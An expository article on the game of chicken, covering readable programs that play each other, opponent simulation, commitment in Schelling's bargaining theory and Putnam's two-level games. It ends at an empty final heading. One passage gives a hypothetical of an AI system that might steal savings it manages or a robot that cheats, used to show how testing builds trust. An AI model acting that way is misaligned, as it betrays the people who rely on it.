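# Why a Responsive, Readable Decision Procedure Loses in the Game of Chicken

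## The game of chicken and programs that read each other

Chicken is a two-player game named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other. Each prefers to go straight while the other swerves. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash, which is the worst result for both. Chicken is one of the basic models of conflict in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Political scientists use it to model crises between states, and biologists, who call it hawk-dove, use it to model animals contesting a territory or some other prize.

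In textbook versions of Chicken, each driver has to guess what the other will do. Sometimes, though, a player is *readable*, meaning that the other side can inspect its decision procedure or reliably predict it. A computer program may have public source code, for example, and a government may behave so regularly that its adversaries can forecast its next step. Being readable often helps a player, because others can check its promises before relying on them. In Chicken it can hurt, because if a player is known to swerve whenever the other side is committed to going straight, the other side has a reason to commit.

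The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best-known political use of the game in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). He described two very fast cars driving toward each other on a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line. He compared them to the governments of East and West under the policy that John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, called brinkmanship. Russell blamed both sides for playing. He predicted that loss of face would in time seem worse than annihilation, and that neither side would then swerve. The game would then no longer be Chicken, because when yielding is worse than crashing, going straight is best whatever the other side does. Social scientists soon began to study the game itself, as in Rapoport and Chammah's article *The Game of Chicken* (1966), published in the *American Behavioral Scientist*.

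### Payoffs and equilibria

Suppose the drivers are Alice and Bob. The table gives Alice's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game is Chicken because each player prefers winning to a tie, a tie to yielding, and yielding to a crash. The particular numbers are a convention. They make a crash ten times as bad as losing face, though a real crash would be worse than that.

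A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could go straight and get 1 instead of 0. Both going straight is not one either, because either could swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. The other two outcomes are equilibria. If Alice goes straight and Bob swerves, Alice already has her best result, and Bob would get −10 instead of −1 by going straight. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. One driver yields in each of these equilibria, and the payoffs don't favour either equilibrium over the other.

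The game has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that Bob goes straight. Going straight is then worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p* to Alice, and swerving is worth −*p*. She is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at *p* = 0.1. The same calculation applies to Bob, so in this mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight 10% of the time. Both swerve 81% of the time, exactly one swerves 18% of the time, and they crash 1% of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is −0.1. Alice wins as often as she yields, so those payoffs cancel, and her expected loss comes entirely from the 1% chance of a crash, which has a payoff of −10.

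A worse crash raises both drivers' expected payoffs in the mixed equilibrium, because they go straight so much less often. If a crash gives each driver −*X* instead of −10, with *X* above 1, each goes straight with probability 1/*X* and expects −1/*X*. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the economist Roger Myerson analysed a close relative of Chicken in which fighting does little harm. Two people may each claim an asset or defer. A sole claimant gets the asset, anyone who defers gets nothing, and if both claim, they fight and each ends up slightly worse off than if they had deferred. With an asset worth 99 and a loss of 1 each from fighting, each claims 99% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, so they fight about 98% of the time. Myerson interprets the two equilibria in which one person claims and the other defers as ownership by the claimant, and the mixed one as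 a society with ill-defined property rights.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists came to the game through the question of why many animals with weapons that could kill a rival of their own species seldom use them that way. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether this restraint could be explained by its benefit to the individual animal rather than to the species. They simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies, including "Hawk", which always fought dangerously, and "Mouse", which fled at the first dangerous move. Hawk's average payoff was 80.0 against Mouse and −19.5 against another Hawk, while Mouse's was 19.5 against Hawk and 29.0 against another Mouse. These payoffs are in the order that defines Chicken. Of the five strategies, Mouse did best against Hawk.

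The 1973 paper has no "Dove" strategy. The familiar two-strategy version appears in Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Two players compete for a prize worth *V*, and an injury lowers a player's payoff by *C* (*D* in the paper). Two hawks fight until one is hurt, so each expects (*V* − *C*)/2. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, who leaves with nothing. Two doves are equally likely to win, so each expects *V*/2. Setting *V* = 2 and *C* = 20 and subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the standard payoffs of Chicken.

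| Own move, other's move | Hawk-dove formula | With V = 2, C = 20 | Less 1 | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, hawk | (V − C)/2 | −9 | −10 | Crash |
| Hawk, dove | V | 2 | 1 | Straight against a swerver |
| Dove, hawk | 0 | 0 | −1 | Swerve against straight |
| Dove, dove | V/2 | 1 | 0 | Both swerve |

Subtracting the same constant from every payoff doesn't change how the choices compare, so the equilibria stay the same. Maynard Smith and Parker found that, when *V* is smaller than *C*, animals with nothing to tell them apart should escalate with probability *V*/*C*, which here is 0.1, as it was for the drivers. They also showed that this mixture is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a rare mutant with a different strategy cannot spread through a population that follows it. With the Chicken payoffs, against mutants who go straight with probability *q*, the 0.1 strategy earns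 10 × (0.1 − *q*)² more than the mutants earn against each other, which is positive for every *q* other than 0.1. Animals don't have to work any of this out because, as Maynard Smith (1989) wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, "natural selection replaces reason."

The one-in-ten figure can describe two different populations. Every animal might escalate in a tenth of its contests, or a tenth of the animals might always escalate and the rest never. An opponent that cannot tell the animals apart faces the same chance of escalation in either population. But Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that ordinary animals would gain from being able to estimate recklessness and avoid Hawks. A Hawk that everyone recognises and avoids wins its prizes without a fight.

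### Moving first, and the floor under a player's payoff

In the game of chicken, suppose Alice chooses first, Bob sees her choice, and she can't change it. If she goes straight, Bob gets −1 by swerving or −10 by crashing, so he swerves. If she swerves, he goes straight. Alice therefore gets 1 by going straight and −1 by swerving, so she goes straight and Bob gets −1. By comparison, her expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is −0.1.

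Moving first gives Alice an advantage only if Bob sees what she did and she is unable or unwilling to undo it. A *commitment* is a step that achieves this by removing or penalising a player's own later options, so that going straight is settled before the other side chooses. Alice could remove the option of swerving by taking off the steering wheel, or penalise it by posting a forfeit that she loses if she swerves. With the forfeit posted, if Bob goes straight, she loses 1 plus the forfeit by swerving and 10 by crashing. A forfeit above 9 therefore makes going straight her best move whatever Bob does.

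Announcing an intention is not enough. Bob may swear beforehand that he will go straight, but once Alice has visibly committed herself, keeping his word gives him a payoff 9 lower than breaking it. Myerson describes the general problem: if a threat's only use is to influence the other side, there is no reason to expect the person who made it to want to carry it out afterwards. The economist Thomas Schelling put that problem at the centre of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build modern equilibrium theory, later credited Schelling as the first to point out the importance of being able to make firm commitments.

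A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them when they reply as well as possible. If Bob goes straight with probability *p*, Alice's best reply earns her the larger of 1 − 11*p* and −*p*. This falls as *p* rises, from 1 when Bob never goes straight, to −0.1 when he does so one time in ten, to −1 when he always does. The minimax payoff in Chicken is therefore −1. Alice can guarantee herself that much by swerving every time, and Bob can hold her to it by going straight every time. The driver who yields in a lopsided equilibrium also gets −1, and so does no better than against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff.

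### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, people write programs to make decisions for them. Each designer submits a program without having seen the other's. Each program receives the text of the other as input and returns an action. The two actions take effect together, and the designers collect the payoffs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the idea to institutions as well as software, since one company can read the bylaws of another.

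Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define the game between programs as follows. Alice's designer submits program A and Bob's submits program B. Alice's action is the output of A run on B, Bob's is the output of B run on A, and the payoffs are those of the original game for that pair of actions. The paper also requires every program to finish running against every other. This restricts which programs can be submitted, because two programs that simulate each other may never finish. Designers may always submit a constant program, which ignores its input and returns one fixed action. In Chicken, one such program is Always Straight.

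Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. Later work builds on the formal treatment by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) in *Program Equilibrium*. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither designer gains by submitting a different one. The least a program equilibrium can give a player is the minimax payoff, which Tennenholtz calls the threat point.

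All three equilibria of Chicken remain equilibria when designers submit programs that read each other. In one, Always Straight meets a program that always swerves. The first designer gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. The second gets −1 and cannot do better, because every program that meets Always Straight gets either −1 or −10. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium in fixed actions carries over as a pair of constant programs. Tennenholtz also lets programs return probabilities, so two programs that each go straight one time in ten form an equilibrium, with an average payoff of −0.1 for each designer. An opponent that reads such a program learns the odds but not the outcome of the draw.

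Programs can also reach results that ordinary players can't reach in the original game, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Myerson's version, two cooperators get 30 each, two defectors get 20 each, and a lone defector gets 50 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so two ordinary players both defect and get 20. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies therefore get 30 each, while a designer who submits any other program against it gets at most 20.

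The test of identical text is fragile, since a stray space in the code is enough to turn cooperation into defection. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls the resulting equilibria "very brittle". Critch and colleagues studied a more robust program, which defects unless it finds a mathematical proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit this program, and it cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit on proof length is high enough.

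A designer can write the same kind of test for Chicken, so that the program goes straight against any opponent that fails it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that detects a defector scores 20 instead of 0 by defecting in return, so the same move protects it and punishes the opponent. In Chicken, the program has to choose between protecting itself and punishing the opponent. Against Always Straight, swerving scores −1 and gives the opponent its best result, while going straight denies the opponent that result but scores −10.

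## How a readable responder is made to yield

A *responder* is a program that plays the best reply to whatever it can verify about its opponent, and plays a fixed default action if it can verify nothing. It goes straight against a program that provably swerves, for a payoff of 1, and swerves against one that provably goes straight.

Suppose Bob publishes a responder, and Alice reads it before she writes her own program. She can work out what any program she might submit would earn against it. If her program always swerves, the responder goes straight and she gets −1. If her program goes straight with a fixed probability *p* above 0.1, the responder's best reply is to swerve, and she expects *p*. That is highest when *p* is 1, and no other program could earn her more, so she submits Always Straight. The responder swerves, Alice gets 1 and Bob gets −1.

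Bob replied correctly but still lost, getting his minimax payoff of −1, because Alice knew in advance what his reply would be.

Alice doesn't need Bob's source code to make him yield. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, in which a human plays against an agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human can't simulate the agent, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. So the human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, and it does. One commenter said that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at chicken. Another objected that a rock has no preferences and so can't win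 anything, which is fair, but the driver who swerves still loses face.

Learning programs can reach the same result without anyone writing a commitment into them. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports experiments in which programs that could predict each other learned to play chicken. Simple learners ended with one always going straight and the other always swerving. More sophisticated learners, which accounted for how their opponent would adjust, could get the opponent to yield. In both examples the paper shows, one learner mostly went straight while the other swerved almost every time. In one of them, the winner was the learner that assumed its opponent would adjust faster. Two examples are too few to tell how often this happens.

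### What the argument requires

The argument depends on three conditions. Bob's program is readable, it reacts to what it learns, and Alice's commitment is both verified and irrevocable.

When Bob's program is unreadable, Alice has to guess whether it is a responder or Always Straight. If she gives a responder probability *q*, committing to go straight is worth *q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 10 to her. Swerving gets her −1 in both cases, since a responder that verifies her swerve also goes straight. She therefore gains by committing only if *q* is above 9/11, or about 82%. A responder is safe if Alice can't tell it apart from enough Always Straight programs to keep *q* below that threshold.

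Suppose instead that Alice can read Bob's program but it ignores its input, so her commitment has no effect on it. Whether this helps Bob depends on what the program does. If it always swerves, Alice goes straight and wins without committing. If it goes straight one time in ten, she gets −0.1 on average whatever she does, so she gains nothing by committing.

Finally, suppose Alice can still change her mind. Her plan to go straight is then only an announcement, and a responder that can verify this has no reason to yield. The rules of a program game prevent a change of mind, because the program Bob's program reads is the one that runs. Outside the theory, this is not guaranteed. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, point out that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

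### When detection is unreliable

Verification can also fail. Suppose the responder detects Alice's commitment with probability *r* and goes straight when it detects nothing. Alice gets 1 if the responder detects her commitment and −10 otherwise, so committing is worth *r* − 10(1 − *r*) = 11*r* − 10 on average.

Whether she gains by committing depends on what she would get otherwise. If the two drivers would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, which gives her −0.1, she gains when *r* is above 0.9. If they would otherwise both swerve, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If she would otherwise have to yield, it is 9/11, or about 0.82. At a detection rate of 85%, committing gives her −0.65, which is better than yielding but worse than the other two alternatives.

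A worse crash raises the first two thresholds. With a crash payoff of −*X*, committing beats the mixed equilibrium when *r* is above 1 − 1/*X* and beats mutual swerving when *r* is above *X*/(*X* + 1). If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as losing face, detection has to work more than 99.9% of the time. The threshold is much lower when failure does little harm. The forum post also discusses a small version of the number game, in which each player asks for $1 or $2 and neither gets anything if both ask for $2. Asking for $2 is better on average than asking for $1 if the other side predicts correctly more than half the time.

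These thresholds hold only for a responder that goes straight when it detects nothing. Other defaults give Alice much better odds.

| Responder's default action | Value to Alice of committing | At r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 11r − 10 | −4.5 |
| Go straight one time in ten | 1.1r − 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Swerve | 1 | 1 |

If the default is to swerve, Alice wins whether or not the responder notices her commitment. If the default is the one-in-ten mixture, any chance of detection makes committing better for her than the mixed equilibrium. Bob can deter her with a default of going straight, but then two such responders that can't verify anything about each other will crash. Alice also has reason to weaken this deterrent by making her program easy to check, so that the responder sees her commitment.

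### The paradox of omniscience

Perfect detection has its own literature, which began in theology. In *Superior Beings*, first published in 1983, Brams (2007) uses game theory to study how a being with supernatural powers would fare in games against ordinary people. Omniscience in these games means foreseeing what the other player will choose. The chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* presents chicken as a game in which this ability is a handicap. The person goes straight, and the superior being foresees this and has to swerve. This works only if the person knows that the superior being can foresee every choice. Brams suggests regarding the loss as what the superior being gives up in return for information about the future.

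Brams's players only rank the four outcomes from best to worst, without ties. Rapoport and Guyer had listed the 78 structurally different two-by-two games of this kind in 1966, and Brams finds the paradox in chicken and five others. Each of the six has two equilibria, and each equilibrium is the best outcome for one player and only second- or third-best for the other. Neither player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other does. One of the other five is a version of the *battle of the sexes*, in which two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different events. Chicken is the harshest of the six, because it is the only one in which whichever player yields gets their third-best outcome. In two more of the 78 games, the person can hold the superior being to a lower-ranked outcome than the person gets, but the person gets only their second-best. Both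 of those games have another outcome that both players prefer, but they can't reach it if the superior being is omniscient and the person knows it.

Brams's solution is to treat the players' choices as a starting position. The players then take turns switching or staying, each looking ahead to how the other will respond, and only the final position counts. Brams later developed this into a general theory of moves, which Macmillan Learning's textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* applies to chicken.

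Suppose both drivers are swerving and Alice considers going straight. Bob could respond by going straight too, which would put them in the crash position. Alice's best move would then be to swerve. That would give Bob his best outcome, so he would not change his move again. Alice would end up yielding, her third-best outcome, instead of keeping the compromise, her second-best. She therefore keeps swerving, and Bob does too for the same reason.

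The theory also makes a win less secure. If Alice is going straight and Bob is swerving, Bob can go straight too, which puts them in the crash position and leaves Alice to swerve out of it. If Alice gets to move first, she therefore does better to return to the compromise. In the crash position, each driver wants the other to move first, and the one who can force this wins. The textbook calls the ability to settle the order of moves "order power".

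This resolution works only if the players can pass through the crash position unharmed. The textbook notes that nobody may be able to move on from a nuclear war, whereas the Soviet Union could still withdraw its missiles from Cuba during the 1962 crisis. The resolution also lets a driver who has gone straight swerve later, so commitments are no longer irrevocable. It doesn't help against Always Straight, which never swerves.

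Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, and that omniscience isn't the only divine property that can be a strategic liability. If "normal games" means games in which each player chooses once, the two positions are compatible, because Brams resolves the paradox by letting the players choose again. Brams also describes a second paradox of omniscience, and grants that letting them do so may not resolve it.

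### Why information can hurt

On average, free information never harms an ideal decision-maker acting alone. Someone planning a walk can ignore the forecast if it doesn't help, and looking at it won't change the weather.

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of such information in a game as the average payoff of a player who sees the other side's action and then makes the best reply, minus the payoff of the best single choice made without seeing it. Against a fixed strategy, this difference is never negative.

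The value of foresight can be large in chicken. Suppose Alice goes straight one time in ten, whatever Bob knows. Without foresight, Bob averages −0.1 at best. With foresight, he gets 1 the nine times in ten that she swerves and −1 the other time, for an average of 0.8, so foresight is worth 0.9 to him. But once Alice learns that he has it, she goes straight every time and he gets −1, which is 0.9 less than he averaged without foresight.

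Bob could ignore what he foresees, as the walker can ignore the forecast. But when he sees that Alice is going straight, ignoring it leaves him 9 worse off, and Alice knows this. He would be safer if Alice knew he couldn't foresee her choice. His foresight also can't hurt him if Alice never learns of it, because she then has no reason to change what she does.

### When one side can simulate the other

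Kovařík and colleagues analyse games in which one player, the simulator, can pay a fixed cost to learn exactly what the other will do, and then makes the best reply. The other player can't tell whether the simulator has simulated them. If a subsidy makes simulating profitable in itself, the simulator always does it, which puts the simulated player in the position of someone who moves first. In chicken, the simulated player goes straight and the simulator swerves.

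The paper says that subsidised simulation can be bad, neutral or even good for the simulator, depending on which equilibrium the players would have reached otherwise. It argues that this is because the mixed equilibrium in games such as chicken is worse for both players than either pure equilibrium. That is true of the battle of the sexes but not of chicken, where each driver gets −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium and the driver who yields in a pure equilibrium gets −1. Subsidised simulation in chicken always leaves the simulator with −1, so the simulator is worse off unless they would have yielded anyway.

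The paper's example of a harmed simulator works a little differently. Without simulation, the second player has a dominant strategy, and the first player's best reply gives the first player 2 and the second player 1. If the first player can simulate, the second player can profitably switch to the other action, and the first player's best reply then gives the first player 1 and the second player 2. This can happen even when simulation is free and voluntary.

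The outcome is less one-sided when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff. Kovařík and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the original game survives exactly when this reduction is at least as large as the value of the information. In chicken's two lopsided equilibria, the other player's action is already certain, so the information is worth nothing and both equilibria survive. The mixed equilibrium survives only if the reduction is at least 0.9. Below that, with the standard payoffs, it is replaced by an equilibrium in which the simulator simulates with probability 9/11 and otherwise goes straight without simulating. The simulated player goes straight with a probability of one-ninth of the reduction. If the reduction is 0.09, that probability is 1%, the simulator's expected payoff is 0.89, and the simulated player's is −1.

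Here the player who can be simulated is the one held to the minimax payoff. The simulator has a 2/11 chance of not looking, so the chance of detection is 9/11, at which committing is worth no more than yielding. A driver who usually looks can therefore do much better than one who always looks. But the payoffs don't rule out another equilibrium, in which the simulated player always goes straight and the simulator swerves without looking.

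Simulating the other player is more reliably useful in other games. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the paper proves that simulation never leaves the simulator worse off. No outcome in such a game is bad for both sides, so the simulated player cannot threaten anything like a crash. Where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust, cheap simulation can help both players. In the paper's example, Alice can pay $7,000 to test whether an AI system will steal the savings she is thinking of letting it manage. Compared with no deal, the equilibrium in which she sometimes tests leaves her $16,250 better off on average and the company behind the system $25,000 better off.

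These results assume that the simulator can predict the other side's random choices. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, drop that assumption, so the simulator learns only the odds. In chicken this doesn't help a simulator who always looks, because the simulated player's best choice is still to go straight with certainty. In trust games the outcome is worse. In one of their examples, Alice gains 20 from a robot that cooperates and loses 100 to one that cheats. If she simulates, the robot's owner can let it cheat almost one time in six and she will still trust it, because her expected gain is slightly positive. But that gain is too small to cover the cost of looking, so in the only equilibrium she walks away. As in chicken, the owner chooses the strategy that takes the most from an opponent who reliably makes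 the best reply.

### The regress

To avoid losing this way, Bob might write a program that goes straight even against Always Straight. If Alice read his program before submitting hers, she would have no reason to submit Always Straight. If she had already submitted it, both would get −10. If Bob's program also goes straight against every other program, it behaves the same as Always Straight.

Suppose each designer must choose between Always Straight and a responder that swerves by default. When two responders meet, each one's action depends on the other's. Neither has a settled action for the other to verify, so both swerve. The payoffs to Alice and Bob are as follows.

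| | Bob submits a responder | Bob submits Always Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice submits a responder** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice submits Always Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

These are the payoffs of chicken, so the designers face the same choice as the drivers, and each wants to commit before the other does. Adopting a rule for choosing programs doesn't help. If Bob's rule is to submit a responder whenever Alice is certain to submit Always Straight, Alice has a reason to make that certain. If his rule is to submit Always Straight regardless, he is doing what he was trying to stop her from doing, and they crash if she has the same rule.

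## Bargaining power from being unable to concede

People knew the advantage of binding oneself first long before anyone wrote programs to play games. Schelling (1956) gave the classic account in *An Essay on Bargaining*, using examples such as house prices, wage talks and foreign aid. He examined what he called pure bargaining, in which both sides would accept any settlement within some range rather than have none, but a gain for one within that range is a loss for the other. At any settlement in that range, at least one side would retreat further if necessary, and the other knows it. So their preferences don't determine where they will settle.

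Schelling argued that a bargainer can settle the matter by giving up the ability to retreat, in a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Pressure can work only on someone who is able to concede. Schelling recalled in 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces Schelling's essay more to aid negotiations between the United States and its allies than to the American struggle with the Soviet Union.

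### A bet on the price of a house

In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000, and the seller knows what it is worth to him. If he just declares that he won't go above $16,000, she has no reason to believe him, because he would still gain by paying $17,000 or $19,000. So he makes the declaration true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000.

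| Price | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,500 | $2,500 | −$2,500 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 |

With the bet in place, the buyer would rather walk away than pay anything above $16,000. A forfeit of $4,000 would have been enough, since he would gain less than that at any higher price. The seller can now sell to him for $16,000 or not sell to him. If the house is worth less than $16,000 to her, she sells, unless she is angry enough to refuse out of spite.

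The situation before the bet is a mild form of chicken. Suppose the house is worth $15,000 to the seller, a figure Schelling didn't give, and she is holding out for $19,000. If one side insists and the other concedes, the one who insists gains $4,000 and the other gains $1,000. If both concede and split the difference, each gains $2,500. If both insist, there is no sale and neither gains anything. This outcome corresponds to the crash in chicken, but it is only $1,000 worse than conceding to someone who insists, so in the mixed equilibrium each side insists 60% of the time and there is no sale 36% of the time.

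Schelling also explained how the seller could defeat the bet. The third party collects the $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party, say, $100 to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The third party gets $100 by agreeing and nothing by refusing. Once the bet is canceled, the buyer is again willing to pay up to $20,000, and the two sides have to bargain over the price again.

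So the bet moves the negotiation to another person, and it commits the buyer only if that person is hard to reach or unwilling to deal. Schelling suggested that the buyer could bet with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. He also imagined firms that would hold such contracts and whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A similar problem arises if an outside company runs Alice's copy of Always Straight and can replace it, because Bob can then make the company an offer.

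### The first firm offer

Schelling set the practical difficulties aside by imagining a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only take it or leave it, and she takes it. If she had said $19,000 first, with the same words, he would have paid that. Bargaining ends as soon as someone makes a firm offer, unless they are bargaining by post and their letters cross, leaving them bound to different prices.

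Schelling then supposed that only some people belong to the cult, and that everyone knows who they are. Members do better because they can give up the freedom to change their minds, which makes any price they name a final offer. A non-member's price is still open to bargaining. A responder is in the same position as a non-member, because its opponent knows it will swerve if that is the better reply, whatever it has announced.

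### Being out of reach

A commitment works only if the other side learns of it, so Schelling concluded that a person may gain from being unable to receive messages. News of the other side's commitment can't deter that person from making their own.

In chicken, suppose Bob goes straight unless he learns that Alice has committed to going straight. If no message can reach him and Alice knows this, she does better to swerve, because he can't learn of any commitment she makes. If she doesn't know this, she may commit, expecting him to swerve, and they crash. Bob's isolation helps him only by changing her decision, so she has to know about it. It also doesn't help him if he swerves by default.

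Schelling applied the same reasoning to threats. A kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't communicate with the victim's friends or relatives. Schelling therefore proposed a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, that would confine all the friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. Being out of town before a threat is made may deter it, but it doesn't help if the sender has already committed to carrying the threat out.

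### Legislatures, union members and public pledges

Outside the imagined culture, bargainers have to find institutions that will bind them. Schelling's first case is a union that wants a $2 wage and expects an offer of $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that management could pay $2, and perhaps even that negotiators who settled for much less would be incompetent. The officials then can't call off the strike threat by accepting less, because they would lose control of the members or lose their own positions.

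A government can point to its legislature in a similar way. If the American executive branch is free to make the best deal it can, its foreign partners may expect it to concede rather than end the talks. If a law fixes its position, and Congress clearly won't reconvene in time to change the law, the partners can see that it cannot concede. National leaders can also make public statements that stir up opinion at home until conceding becomes politically impossible.

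Schelling cautioned that such commitments are hard to establish and that neither side may know exactly how strong they are. Both sides may be able to make them, though not equally easily. A democratic government and a totalitarian one, for instance, may differ in how well public opinion can bind them. If a bargainer demands more than the other side can concede, there is no deal.

The other side can also weaken a commitment. Staking a reputation on a position works only if the public knows both the opening demand and the final result, so the opponent may insist on secret talks. The opponent may also make the result hard to compare with the demand, for example by replacing part of a wage increase with fringe benefits, which gives the committed side an excuse to concede.

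### Two-level games

Schelling's remarks about legislatures became part of a larger theory of diplomacy. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a *two-level game*. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one level, and domestic groups decide whether to ratify the result at the other. They may ratify it by a formal vote, or informally, as when unions agree to cooperate with an austerity programme. A country's *win-set* is the set of agreements that its domestic groups would ratify.

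Suppose two countries are dividing gains of 100, and each will ratify any agreement that gives it at least 20. The first country's share can then be anything from 20 to 80. If the second country begins to require a larger majority for ratification, and so will accept no less than 50, the first can get at most 50. The second country's smaller win-set, the range of agreements it will ratify, has improved its bargaining position. But if its minimum rises to 85, no division satisfies both countries and the talks fail. Putnam made the same point with a diagram.

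Putnam's examples include the Panama Canal treaty, which needed the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. The Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least sixty-seven senators would have to accept it. President Jimmy Carter told Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification. The limit on concessions was somewhat flexible, because the White House was also winning over wavering senators with inducements such as public works projects.

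A tight constraint at home also makes a negotiator's promises less reliable. In the Kennedy Round trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a practice called the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to ratify the change. Putnam calls this *involuntary defection*, because the negotiator is unable, rather than unwilling, to keep the promise. If the other side fears involuntary defection, it will demand more in return for a deal that may never take effect.

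A win-set is therefore most useful when the other side believes that the proposed deal is certain to pass and that a deal slightly better for them would probably fail. Before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, Carter sent a senator to Germany and then discussed his own political problems at length with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. According to Putnam, this convinced Schmidt that Carter couldn't lift controls on American oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981.

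But governments often misread each other's domestic politics. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about it. He also cites Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's study of international crises, in which decision-makers rarely tried to assess their opponents' internal politics and did poorly when they tried. Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate the opposition they face at home, so a domestic constraint is much harder to verify than one written in code.

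### Whether domestic constraints win concessions

The *Schelling conjecture*, the claim that constraints at home win concessions abroad, holds in formal models only under certain conditions. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, analysed trade agreements that an executive negotiates and a legislature must ratify. In their model without elections, the executive can use a hawkish legislature to extract concessions only if the legislature is not too hawkish. With an election, the executive is less sure of what the legislature will accept, and a more divided government makes ratification more likely to fail and weakens the executive's influence over the foreign country.

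In Schelling's example of Congress only one side is bound, but foreign governments have legislatures and voters too. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, modelled a negotiation in which both sides face constraints. If one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the more constrained side gets a better deal than it would if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. But when the sides have incomplete information, the opposite can happen. This agrees with the result for chicken, where committing to go straight helps only if the other driver is likely enough to detect the commitment.

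In the division of 100, everyone in a country wants it to get the largest share, so a constraint rules out only bad deals. But domestic groups often disagree about what a good deal is. Putnam gives the example of the Treaty of Versailles, which some American opponents thought too harsh on the losing side and others thought too lenient. Humphreys, a political scientist, notes that a small win-set can also exclude outcomes the negotiator would have liked.

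*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) observes that formal ratification of international agreements is rare. In its model, there is no ratification, but a leader must satisfy voters to stay in office. The advantages of being a hawk can then lead hawkish leaders to reject good deals or accept worse ones than doves would.

Evidence from real negotiations is mixed. Meunier and her co-authors (2000) studied trade talks between the United States and the European Union and credited the EU's frequent successes to institutions that constrain its negotiators. But the EU's very large market would give it leverage even if its negotiators were free to concede, and a study of one pair of trading partners can't easily separate the two effects.

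The main case in Putnam's article doesn't fit the conjecture well. At Bonn, Germany agreed to extra government stimulus worth 1% of its national product, while Carter promised to decontrol oil prices and Japan promised faster growth. Putnam concluded that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority in each government already favoured what foreigners were demanding. Schmidt posed as reluctant, but privately he wanted the stimulus and found the foreign pressure useful against opponents at home. Domestic division made agreement easier here, and Schmidt's apparent inability to concede was partly a performance. Milne (2011) also disputes Putnam's theory in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, using archival research on the Vietnam War talks.

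### The objection from real crises

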